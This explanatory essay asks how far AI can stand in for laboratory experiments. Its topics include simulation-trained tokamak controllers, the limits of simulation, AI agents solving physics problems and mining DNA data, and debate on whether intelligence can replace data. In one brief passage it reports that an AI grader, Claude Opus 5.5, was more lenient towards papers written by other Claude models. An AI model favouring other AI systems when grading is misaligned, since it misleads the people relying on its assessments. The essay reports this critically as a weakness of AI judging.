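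The faster source of data can be another measurement instead of a calculation. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) describes a model that predicts the result of a slow measurement from a fast one and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. An agent uses the uncertainty to decide, for each candidate, whether the slow measurement is worth running.

### Rehearsing in a digital twin

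Researchers can also use simulation to develop robotic workflows before running them in the laboratory. A group at the University of Liverpool spent three years building a robotic workflow for solid-state chemistry entirely in the laboratory. Several of its members then worked with a team in Toronto on a simulator. *MATTERIX* (Darvish, Sohal and colleagues, 2026) presents the simulator as a way to try out such workflows first. It models robot arms, glassware, poured liquids, powders, heat and simple reactions, and can run thousands of copies of a scene at once. The team developed workflows in the simulator and then ran them on real robots.

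Bai and colleagues found that the robot in the Toronto system that made quantum dots could often carry a plate across the room exactly as planned in its digital twin. Gripping a plate or pushing it into a tight holder still needed trials on the real arm, because small errors in the twin's geometry matter at the scale of a millimetre. The twin also let the agent check 10,000 combinations of equipment position and gripping angle for a cramped glovebox, in ten rounds of 1,000, which would have been tedious to do physically.

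### A plasma controller trained in simulation

One of the clearest successes is in fusion research. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost their electrons. A plasma with a tall cross-section keeps its heat better, but it tends to slide up or down into the wall. Engineers normally prevent this with separate controllers, which they must redesign for each new plasma shape.

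*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici et al., 2022) describes one small neural network that replaced the set of controllers. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained it in a simulator of TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. The simulator calculated the currents in the coils and vessel, and found the plasma shape in which magnetic force balances pressure. The network read the magnetic sensors and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times per simulated second, and it was rewarded for keeping the plasma close to the target shape, position and current. Training used 5,000 copies of the simulator and usually took one to three days.

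The team then ran the network on the real machine without adjusting it. A conventional controller started each plasma and handed control to the network after a fraction of a second. In the basic test, which moved, stretched and reshaped the plasma over about 0.9 seconds, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the current and 0.75 centimetres in the outline, within the team's targets of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. Other networks produced several shapes that physicists study, and one held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 0.2 seconds.

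The outline errors should be treated with some caution because the outline cannot be measured directly. The team calculated it from the magnetic readings, using the same force-balance equation as the simulator. That method is accurate to about a centimetre when checked against camera images. The cameras also showed the two plasmas, so the main result does not depend on the equation.

Several precautions helped the controller to transfer:

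- The team measured the delays, noise and offsets of the real sensors and power supplies, and built them into the simulator.
- In each training run it varied the plasma's pressure, resistance and current profile within ranges taken from past experiments. The network could not see these values, so it had to learn to cope with all of them.
- It ended a run, with a penalty, whenever the plasma entered conditions that the simulator was known to represent badly. This stopped the network from exploiting the simulator's flaws.

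Feedback probably mattered just as much. In the tallest plasma that the team controlled, a vertical displacement would grow exponentially, at a rate of more than 1,400 per second, if nothing opposed it. In 10 milliseconds it would grow by a factor of about 1.2 million, so an error of one micrometre would become more than a metre. No simulation could be accurate enough to set the voltages in advance. But the network took a new reading every 0.1 milliseconds, in which time an error grows by about 15%, so the simulator only had to be accurate enough for the network to learn the right correction.

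Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, did the same on a larger tokamak in San Diego. Their controllers reached the target from the first discharge. The first set was trained in a simulator where the plasma had no outside heating and cooled during each run. On the real machine, those controllers kept the plasma's outline and centre within 2 centimetres of the target at low pressure, but the errors grew as heating raised the pressure, and in one discharge the plasma's outer edge moved much closer to the wall.

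For the second set, the team fed the simulator temperature and density profiles measured on the machine, scaled up or down at random. The outline then stayed within about 1.5 centimetres, whatever the heating. The X-point, where the plasma's boundary crosses itself, was still typically 4 centimetres off in height, but only 0.4 centimetres off horizontally. Its height depends on the current near the plasma's edge, which the training had not controlled. Subbotin and colleagues conclude that the difference between the model and the real plasma now causes most of the remaining error.

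Training each controller took about 500,000 simulated steps of one millisecond each, or more than eight minutes of plasma. Nobody would do this on a real tokamak, because real discharges last seconds and a half-trained controller could damage the machine. The error figures for the second set came from 11 discharges. Simulation replaced nearly all the trial and error, but its settings relied on measurements from earlier experiments.

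Newer work applies the method to harder tasks, so far in simulation. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained one controller to start up a plasma in a model of EAST, a Chinese tokamak. It formed the intended type of plasma in 86% of 1,024 simulated start-ups and held it to the end in 58%. At the highest target currents, it held the plasma to the end in 28% of start-ups, though the team thinks many of those targets are physically out of reach.

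Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, trained a controller for a plasma the size of ITER's, the giant tokamak under construction in France. Training took up to 4,000 simulated discharges of 200 seconds each, or more than nine days of plasma. The controller still worked well when they tested it, without retraining, on two other models of how heat escapes. This is a good test of whether a controller works only in the simulator it was trained on, but weaker evidence about a real machine. All the versions leave out the behaviour of the fuel supply and of the power supplies, which Degrave and colleagues considered important enough to measure.

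According to Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025), Commonwealth Fusion Systems would use DeepMind's TORAX simulator to plan the operation of its SPARC tokamak before the machine was fully switched on. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *How NVIDIA AI and simulation libraries and Siemens tools can accelerate fusion* says that some conventional simulations take weeks, and claims that AI models trained on them run millions of times faster. That speed would let physicists test settings between discharges, but it would not correct errors in the original simulations.

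### Why simulations fail

Some simulations solve approximate equations. Smidt (2026), in *Physics Is Different*, notes that the Schrödinger equation, which in principle describes all atoms and molecules, can be solved exactly only for hydrogen. Everything larger needs an approximation. The usual one, density functional theory, systematically underestimates band gaps, the energy an electron needs to carry current through a semiconductor. Different density functional theory programs agree to within a few thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, but this shows only that they solve the same approximate equations correctly.

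A second obstacle is that simulations can follow only a limited number of atoms for a limited time. To follow moving atoms, software has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second). At a thousand steps per second of computing, simulating one microsecond takes 12 days and simulating one second would take about 32,000 years, while the A-Lab heated its powders for four hours. A powder grain a thousandth of a millimetre across contains around 100 billion atoms, far more than such simulations usually follow.

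A simulation can also leave out a substance that is present in the real experiment. In July 2023 a calculation on an ideal crystal of LK-99 found flat electron bands, which many people took as a sign of superconductivity, but no calculation on an ideal crystal could reveal the copper sulphide in the real samples. The published mechanism for the "metal-free" coupling likewise left out the palladium that nobody knew was there.

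Other failures come from processes that nobody put in the model. MATTERIX checks whether a recipe will work by comparing it with a database of known reactions. It could not have predicted the seven-part molecule that robots found in the Biginelli reaction, because the reaction that forms it was in no database. A model of how two powders react would not have shown the phosphorus evaporating from one of the A-Lab's samples unless someone had included evaporation.

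Another problem is that models that learn from data are good at interpolation but poor at extrapolation, according to *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* (Duraisamy, 2025). They do well on cases that resemble their training data, and discoveries often do not. Machine-learned force fields, which predict the forces on atoms, are an example. Most early general-purpose versions learned from crystals whose atoms were close to their resting positions. *Systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials* (Deng, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that three of them underestimated the forces on atoms that were far from rest, such as those at surfaces or moving through a crystal. The error was so regular that, once it had been found, adding very little extra training data largely corrected it.

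### How a small energy error grows

The rate of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier that the molecules have to cross:

rate ∝ exp(−E / RT)

Here E is the barrier, T is the temperature above absolute zero and R is the gas constant. At room temperature RT is only 0.59 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), so a small error in E has a large effect. The same formula links a drug's binding energy to how strongly it binds its target.

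| Error in energy (kcal/mol) | Predicted rate or binding constant is wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 29 |
| 3 | 158 |

Chemists call an error of 1 kcal/mol "chemical accuracy", but that may not be accurate enough for a decision. Suppose a catalyst can produce two mirror-image forms of a drug, and a calculation puts the barrier to the unwanted form 2 kcal/mol higher than the barrier to the wanted one. The predicted product is 97% pure. If the calculation is off by 1 kcal/mol, the real purity could be 84% or 99.4%, and a chemist would discard the catalyst at 84% but keep it at 99.4%.

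Errors in calculated energies matter less at higher temperatures. At 1,000 °C, an error of 1 kcal/mol changes a rate by a factor of only about 1.5. Errors also tend to cancel when a calculation compares two similar molecules, because it gets both wrong in the same way. This makes it easier to rank similar molecules than to predict how any one of them will behave.

### Physics

Simulations are most reliable in areas of physics where the equations are well tested and software can solve them. The predicted and measured values of the electron's magnetism agree to about one part in a trillion. Even this prediction depends on the strength of the electromagnetic force, which has to be measured in another experiment.

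Such equations can stand in for data that nobody could collect. LIGO, the observatory that detects gravitational waves, now uses a neural network called Aframe to find signals within seconds. There are far too few real events to train it, so, as Smidt describes, researchers calculated millions of signals from equations that physicists trust. They mixed these with real detector noise, which comes from earthquakes, air conditioners and other things that nobody can calculate. Many of the AI models at the Large Hadron Collider also train on simulated collisions. Physicists there keep checking the models against real control samples, and retrain them on real collisions, because a flaw in the simulation could otherwise look like a new particle.

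This approach fails when electrons interact strongly. In a simple model of a solid, each site has four possible states: empty, holding one electron of either spin, or holding both. Ten sites have about a million combinations and 50 have about 10³⁰, too many for any computer to store. Physicists have to approximate, and the approximations can get basic facts wrong. Standard density functional theory predicts that lanthanum copper oxide, the parent of a family of high-temperature superconductors, is a metal, but it is an insulator. Some newer versions get this right, but physicists already knew the answer when they tested them. Nobody can yet reliably calculate the temperature at which a new material of this family would superconduct, so Periodic Labs will have to make and test materials in its search for a better superconductor.

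### Chemistry

For ordinary molecules, the errors of widely used versions of density functional theory are typically a few kcal/mol, which corresponds to factors of tens or hundreds in the table above. Machine learning is reducing these errors. In *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, Luise, Huang and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) trained a new version on very accurate, computationally demanding calculations. Its error was below 1 kcal/mol for the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms. Catalysts that contain a metal atom and reactions in a solvent are harder to simulate accurately.

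Machine-learned force fields instead address the limits on simulation size and duration. According to Smidt, they are nearly as accurate as density functional theory and orders of magnitude faster, which allows simulations thousands of times larger or longer. But a force field trained on density functional theory inherits its biases, and Smidt concludes that checks against experiments or better theory remain indispensable.

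*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), by Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes the largest use of such models so far in the search for materials. Its neural network, GNoME, predicts the energy of a crystal. The researchers checked GNoME's candidates with density functional theory and added the results to its training data. The search found 2.2 million structures that looked stable when compared with previously known materials. About 381,000 of them remained stable when the new structures were also compared with one another.

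"Stable" here means that no mixture of other known crystals with the same overall composition has a lower calculated energy. Other groups had independently made 736 of the structures, which is encouraging because GNoME was not trained on those experiments. These 736 are only 0.2% of the total, but chemists have never tried to make most of the rest. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful.

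One problem is that the calculation applies to ordered crystals at absolute zero, so it leaves out the effect of random mixing at high temperature. In Mg₃NiO₄, the A-Lab target that turned out to be disordered, random mixing of magnesium and nickel lowers the free energy, which determines stability, by about 31 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom at 1,000 °C. To survive in the furnace, an ordered version would need an energy advantage larger than that.

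Computed stability also doesn't show how to make a compound. A stable compound may never form if its ingredients first turn into something else that is slow to react, as happened in the first attempts at CaFe₂P₂O₉. And a filter that kept only the most stable crystals would wrongly reject diamond, which is slightly less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure. GNoME is therefore best seen as a very long list of candidates. For most of them, someone still has to work out how to make the compound and then check the product.

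### Biology

Biology has good simulations for some small, well-defined questions, such as how much more tightly a protein will bind one drug candidate than a chemically similar one. *The maximal and current accuracy of rigorous protein-ligand binding free energy calculations* (Ross et al., 2023) found that careful calculations can predict this about as well as one laboratory's measurements reproduce another's. Simulation can therefore replace many of these tests, provided that researchers have already measured the protein's structure and the candidates resemble known binders.

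No set of equations describes a whole cell, so several groups have instead trained neural networks on gene activity in millions of cells, hoping to predict what happens when someone switches a gene on or off. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven such networks. One test used a published experiment in which researchers had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The networks learned from the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half.

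The simplest baseline multiplied the two genes' separate effects. If turning up gene A doubles the activity of a third gene and turning up gene B triples it, the rule predicts that turning up both raises it sixfold. Every network had a larger error than this rule, which by design cannot predict interactions between the genes. For genes that nobody had perturbed in the training data, no network consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a prediction that every gene has the average effect. Training on other experiments in which genes had been switched off helped, but training on large collections of undisturbed cells added little.

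Later work has improved on this, though by how much is disputed. In June 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released a model called State. According to *Predicting cellular responses to perturbation across diverse contexts with State* (Adduri and colleagues, 2025), it was trained on more than 100 million perturbed cells, and on large datasets it was over 30% better than earlier methods at telling the effects of different perturbations apart. Miller and colleagues (2025) argue, in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, that the usual scores were at fault. A model can score well by predicting that little happens if the score averages over thousands of genes, most of which hardly change.

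Both sides may be right, because a model can beat guessing on a well-designed score and still do no better than adding two numbers on a particular task. A modest improvement over guessing is valuable to a laboratory choosing which 100 of 20,000 genes to test. But if the laboratory needs to know whether switching off a particular gene will kill a particular tumour cell, the published results do not yet justify skipping the test. State also relied on data from 100 million perturbed cells, so better simulation in this field has so far required more experiments.

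### Where a simulator can stand in for a test

If a simulator leaves out a process, every run will leave it out, so agreement between runs doesn't show that the simulator is right. The only way to find out is to compare its predictions with measurements, and it can be trusted only under the conditions those comparisons cover. For example, the San Diego controllers made larger errors at pressures outside the range they had trained on.

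Within the tested range, though, a simulation calibrated on a few measurements can replace many experiments. Bai and colleagues' agent built a model of how liquid moves through the tubes of a flow reactor and calibrated it on five packets of liquid. It then predicted when liquid would arrive in twelve further runs of 5 to 10 minutes, always to within 1.4 seconds. The agent also designed a new pump program with a 45-second pause, and liquid came out for 94.5 seconds, compared with a predicted 94.6. Someone planning a hundred pump programs on that machine has no reason to test each one first. But all these tests used a single solvent with the lamp off, so a thicker liquid, or a reaction that gives off gas, would need new measurements.

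A simulation can sometimes be trusted beyond the conditions that somebody has already measured. Physicists calculated the gravitational waves from colliding black holes before anyone had detected one, using general relativity, which had been tested mainly in much weaker gravity. When LIGO recorded its first collision in 2015, the signal matched the calculations. A theory that has passed many different tests can thus be trusted some way beyond them, but it is much harder to justify the same trust in a neural network that has only been fitted to data. Physicists still needed the detector to confirm that general relativity held in such strong gravity.

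A self-driving laboratory can find where its simulator stops being reliable by continuing to run some real tests, including a few on recipes that the simulator rates poorly. If it tests only the highest-rated recipes, it will find the ones that the simulator overrates but miss good ones that it rated too low.

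## How far does AI get in science without a laboratory?

In software-only research, an AI reads, reasons, computes and analyses existing data, but orders no new physical experiments. How far it gets depends mostly on how easily somebody can check its answers, which is also the starting point of Periodic Labs' argument. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows how widely this varies. A program can check a mathematical proof in seconds and a density functional theory calculation takes hours, while an attempt to make a new material can take months and produce a result that still needs interpreting.

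### Mathematics and programming

In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch used fast automated checking to make progress on mathematical problems. A language model wrote short programs, a computer ran and scored each one, and the model received the best as examples for its next attempt. One task was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions along each axis, so that no three points lie on a line, counting lines that wrap around at the edges. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. To check the set, a computer takes each of its 130,816 pairs of points, works out the one point that would complete the line, and confirms that this point is not in the set.

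Proofs are hard to check by reading, but a mathematician or an AI can write them in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that rejects any step that does not follow from earlier ones. An AI can then try thousands of wrong steps, because the program will catch them. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof, with a formal version, that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down in a finite time even when the flow starts out smooth. This was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Another AI proof, also formalised in Lean, is about an infinite grid in which each link is open with a fixed probability. Above a threshold probability, the open links form an infinite connected cluster, and the proof shows that exactly at the threshold they do not. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) cites both results and adds that some of the people who prompted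 AI agents to solve open problems had no formal training in mathematics.

A proof assistant cannot check whether a formal statement matches what mathematicians meant, so a person still has to read the statement. Tests of ordinary programs are weaker than formal proofs because they cover only the cases somebody thought of.

### Theoretical physics

A calculation in theoretical physics is harder to check than a formal proof but easier to check than a claim about a material. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists, each with a numerical answer that nobody could guess. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. One is to find a property of a black string, a stretched kind of black hole, in four dimensions. A published paper solves a five-dimensional version, so the solver has to find that paper, adapt its equations and solve them numerically,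 correctly handling the points where they become infinite.

GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 problems right when it could search the web and run code, at about $2.30 a problem. The one it missed required working backwards from a curve to the equation that had produced it. Without the web it got 46, which suggests that it had memorised much of the literature. Weaker models made cruder mistakes, such as using the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

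At first Chandra and colleagues marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When the experts rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors, and Astra's answers matched the corrected versions. The experts probably looked hardest where the model disagreed with them, so a mistake that both had copied from the same paper could have survived. But an AI that can find errors in a specialist's private calculations is already useful as a checker.

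The same model did far worse on whole projects in *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026). Forty-two physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks, with instructions like those a professor might give at the start of a project. The agent had up to ten hours to read the literature, choose a method, produce numerical results and write a paper. To pass, it had to get the numbers right and meet every criterion the physicist considered essential. Astra passed 23% of its attempts. The best performer, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 46 of 168 (27%). Its numbers were correct in 77 attempts, but 31 of those missed at least one essential criterion.

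An AI reviewer graded these papers. People then read all 168 attempts by one version of Astra and decided that the reviewer had wrongly failed nine. About half of the genuine failures involved loose reasoning. In a typical case, an agent tested its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption as the result. About a third of the failures showed poor judgement about what mattered, such as which source of error in an experiment was the largest. Gaps in physics knowledge and wrong calculations were seldom the problem.

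*PHYRD* (2026), a collection of problems about reproducing and extending published theory, likewise warns that getting the right number does not make the argument valid. TheoPhysEval graded only the numbers, so its 98% score measures calculation, as Chandra and colleagues also say. They think agents have made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics because a well-posed calculation comes late in research, after someone has built a theory, found a good question and turned it into something solvable. In their experience, agents often propose dull problems and are slow to swap a hopeless problem for an easier one that is still interesting. They cannot quantify this, but the failures in *FrontierPhysics* fit it well. The gap may be closing, since GPT-5.6 Sol passed 7% of attempts there and the later GPT-6.1 Sol passed 20%.

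### An odd pattern in old DNA

Some discoveries may need no new data, because databases hold far more than anyone has examined. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues note in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that collections of DNA and protein sequences double every four years. The usual programs search them for features specified in advance, so they miss unexpected ones. An expert reading the raw sequences might notice these, but no expert can read billions of entries.

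Yoon and colleagues at Anthropic used a single brief to ask agents running Claude Mythos 5 to search 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins for new systems built around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that the agents ran for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. They scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to review.

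In the most striking report, an agent on a side investigation was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria when it noticed a repeating pattern. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The system it found consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. Its layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes, but it lacks the genes that accompany CRISPR.

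Anthropic's scientists then found in the laboratory that the row of repeats produces a set of separate short RNAs. In another group's published measurements, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of one virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so they probably serve some function in the virus. But the team has not shown that the enzyme is active, or that it works on these RNAs. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), appeared on 23 September and still described the function as unknown when last modified on 28 October.

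Biologists worked out what CRISPR does from existing data, but they needed an experiment to confirm it. They noticed the repeats in 1987. In 2005, several groups used software to compare the DNA between the repeats with public databases, found matches to viruses, and proposed that CRISPR was an immune system. In 2007, researchers confirmed this by showing that bacteria became resistant to a virus after adding pieces of its DNA to their CRISPR repeats. The new system has neither a hypothesis like this nor a test yet. By comparison, when MIT's McGovern Institute (2025) announced TIGR, a family of systems its scientists had also found by searching natural diversity, it could already report that TIGR uses RNA to find specific sites on DNA and that the scientists could redirect it.

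Even the novelty of Claude's CRISPR-like discovery is disputed. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had steered the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had said in September that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them. If both are right, two groups found the same thing independently, which makes the finding more credible but less remarkable.

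An agent can also make mistakes before it analyses anything. Laura Luebbert and her colleagues asked several AI agents to fetch sequences from a public database of viruses, and even the strongest models were not accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. When a conventional program did the fetching, accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

### Hypotheses for people to test

Other systems make proposals that only a laboratory can check. Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Science*, classify Robin, Google's AI co-scientist and Kosmos as systems that reason without acting on the physical world.

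FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, built the AI system Robin to search the literature, propose experiments and analyse the results. For dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, Robin suggested helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away waste, and listed drugs that might do this. People tested some of them on cultured cells. The best-known success was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Robin also proposed a follow-up measurement, which showed that the drug raised the activity of ABCA1, a gene whose protein pumps fats out of cells. This suggests how the drug may work, but to show that ABCA1 is responsible, somebody would have to block the gene and see whether the benefit disappears.

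The AI co-scientist uses several agents to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Gary Peltz's group at Stanford asked it for ways to treat liver scarring, then used laboratory-grown liver tissue to test drugs aimed at three targets it suggested. Drugs for two of the three targets reduced the scarring, while two drugs that Peltz had picked himself did not. The result is encouraging, but five drugs are far too few to show whether the AI chooses better than the scientist.

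José Penadés's group at Imperial College London asked the same system how certain pieces of DNA manage to spread between species of bacteria. Its top answer was that they pick up tails from different viruses, which the group had already found in experiments but not yet published. The system therefore reached a correct answer by reasoning, though the group's earlier papers contained some of the clues.

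Kosmos, from the FutureHouse spin-off Edison Scientific, analyses a dataset that scientists give it and writes a report. In 2025, scientists checked 102 statements from its reports and judged 79% to be accurate, but only 58% of those that interpreted the combined evidence. Its developers also presented seven findings. Three matched results that human researchers had already reached but Kosmos had not seen, and four were new. Kosmos ordered no experiments, so the 79% measures how often its statements agreed with the data and the literature, and is weak evidence of how often its predictions would hold up in a laboratory.

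In all these cases, people chose which proposals deserved a test, and developers publicise the ones that worked. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, accepts that laboratories have confirmed several AI findings but calls the full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, "still often anecdotal".

Work on protein binders, which are proteins designed to stick to a chosen target, provides something closer to a real success rate. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* gives Anthropic's figures for a regulatory protein called RBX1. Of the designs by Claude Mythos Preview, 40% bound to it, against 3.7% of the designs people had entered in an earlier competition. The entrants may have had less experience or older tools, so the gap probably overstates the AI's advantage over a good specialist. Anthropic's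 *Claude accelerates protein design* reports more modestly that Claude matched or outperformed leading human experts. Binding is only the first thing a protein drug has to do, but a 40% success rate means a laboratory can expect to find a binder after testing a handful of designs.

### The verification gap

Bisht and colleagues argue that current systems make good assistants but are badly suited to working alone. One reason is that an AI that has read only published papers misses most of what a chemist learns at the bench, such as which published recipes need an unwritten adjustment and which materials several groups have tried and abandoned without reporting it. They cite a 2016 study by Raccuglia and colleagues, in which a model that learned from unpublished failed reactions beat experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new crystals.

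They also asked 12 leading models for hypotheses in two fields of natural science, and found that the models' ideas resembled one another. Running ten models may therefore be a poor substitute for consulting ten scientists. They warn that a model trained on the consensus would probably have rejected Dan Shechtman's 1982 diffraction pattern, which broke the accepted rules for crystals and later won him a Nobel prize. This is speculation, and at least one recent case suggests otherwise, because the agent that noticed the DNA repeats was following up something that did not fit.

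Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined what outsiders can check about 24 systems. They found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the records needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% reported any method for checking whether their results were new. These figures are rough, partly because the researchers who classified the papers agreed less often about novelty than about released code. Most of the systems also do research on AI itself, where checking should be easy, so systems for chemistry or biology could look better or worse.

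Many systems rely on a language model to judge their output, which is risky. Ding and colleagues recall that when ChemCrow's developers used GPT-4 as a judge, it could not reliably tell correct from flawed chemistry. Today's models are much better, but bias can remain. When You and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade some of the physics papers, it was more lenient towards papers by other Claude models.

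The best reply to these critics is that databases already hold a lot of evidence, and that models do much better when something other than a model checks their work. FunSearch and the formal proofs strongly support the second point, because a program could reject every wrong answer, and Luebbert's result supports it too. The first point depends on the kind of data. A DNA sequence is a raw measurement that nobody selected for being a success, so an AI can find things in it that its collectors missed. The chemical literature consists mostly of recipes that worked, and an AI can't recover the failed ones by rereading it. A laboratory that logs every failed run would supply what Bisht and colleagues say is missing, but the research would then no longer be software-only.

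### Physics, chemistry and biology

In physics, AI now matches specialists at much of the calculation needed to work out what a well-tested theory predicts. Existing data can also yield new discoveries. For example, a better search of LIGO's archive could find black hole collisions that earlier software missed. New measurements are necessary when nobody can solve the equations, as with high-temperature superconductors, or when the theory is in doubt. An AI agent could show that two theories of gravity are both mathematically consistent, but only observation can show which one describes the universe.

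In chemistry, calculation is good at ranking similar molecules and raising doubts, as it did about the "metal-free" coupling, but only a new analysis could find the palladium. An AI that had read the older papers could have prevented much of the A-Lab dispute by finding the known versions of the lab's compounds before anybody announced a discovery. Determining whether the tin and antimony in one of those compounds are ordered requires a new measurement.

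Models of whole cells are still unreliable, so biology gains less from calculation than other sciences do. It may gain the most from existing data, though, because sequencing machines produce far more than biologists can read. An AI can establish from existing records that a family of genes exists, which species carry it and when a virus switches it on. Finding out what the new enzyme does will take experiments, such as testing whether it copies the short RNAs, or deleting its gene to see what the virus can no longer do. Finding out whether ripasudil slows the loss of sight, which is what matters to patients, would require a clinical trial.

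## Would a far more capable AI still need experiments?

Today's AI can find a new family of enzymes in existing data, but it can't determine what the enzymes do. A more capable system might be able to, or there might be a limit that applies to any reasoner. People disagreed about this before today's AI existed, and two essays from 2008 still represent the two extremes of the debate.

### The case that intelligence can replace data

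Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a short story by an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars start to flicker once a second, and astronomers realise the flickers form a binary message. It stops after a month and a half and 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte. Scientists study it for ten years and conclude that it is a picture of a world with different physics. A new picture arrives every ten years, and by the fifth, their theory predicts the picture almost exactly. Eventually they outwit the senders, who never suspect how clever the recipients are.

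The people in the story stand for a very capable AI, and the slow, dim aliens stand for us. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his data. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

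In *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?*, Anandkumar (2026) also wants AI to reduce the need for experiments, but for a different reason. She thinks science has plenty of ideas and too few tests, so an AI that only proposes more ideas adds to the backlog of untested ones. She proposes building AI simulators that learn from data and also obey known physical equations. Her best example is a catheter whose inner shape stops bacteria from swimming up it into the body. An AI simulated the flow and designed the shape, which cut contamination about a hundredfold. The design needed only one set of physical tests instead of the usual trial and error.

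Anandkumar led the team that invented this type of simulator, and she chose a problem whose equations are well known. She also accepts that AI trained only on data struggles with cases unlike its training examples. Her argument therefore supports doing fewer experiments, and only in some fields.

### The case that the world sets the pace

In *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008), the technology writer Kevin Kelly coined the title word for the belief that intelligence alone solves problems. His main examples are ageing and cancer. Nobody has the data to explain how cells age, and collecting it means waiting for cells and animals to live and die. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles. Kelly expects computer models of cells, but points out that somebody has to check those too, and the checks can go only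 as fast as real cells do.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei argues that this AI would speed up science, but that several things would still limit it. Cells grow at a fixed speed, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before. Some data do not exist, which is why particle physicists have more theories than they can test. Some systems are chaotic, and more intelligence helps very little in predicting them.

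Weather is an example of chaos. If a small error in today's measurements doubles every two days, measuring a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days. Better reasoning can remove errors from the forecasting model, but the starting measurements have to come from instruments.

*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) assumes that AI has become better and cheaper than people at nearly all scientific work on a computer. Laboratories would then be short of beam time, telescope time and rare samples rather than ideas. DeBardeleben accepts the objection that a clever AI would also make it cheaper to choose and interpret experiments, but replies that inference cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made. His reply is sound, although he works at Los Alamos, a national laboratory that would gain if science came to depend more on big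 facilities.

### Twenty tests for a million candidates

Information theory gives a lower limit on the number of tests. Suppose that exactly one of a million recipes works and there is no reason to favour any of them. A yes-or-no test can at best halve the list. If each test has k distinguishable outcomes, then n tests can tell apart at most kⁿ candidates, so finding one among N takes

n ≥ log N / log k

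The minimum is 20 yes-or-no tests, because 19 can tell apart only 524,288 recipes, while 20 can tell apart 1,048,576. If each test has five possible outcomes, the minimum is nine, because eight tests can tell apart only 390,625 recipes, while nine can tell apart 1,953,125. Yudkowsky accepts the same limit when he writes that one new bit cannot be expected to remove more than half of the remaining probability.

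Noise raises the minimum number of tests. If a yes-or-no test is wrong 10% of the time, it provides at most 0.53 bits of information, and finding the recipe with near certainty takes about 38 tests. If the test is wrong 30% of the time, it takes about 168.

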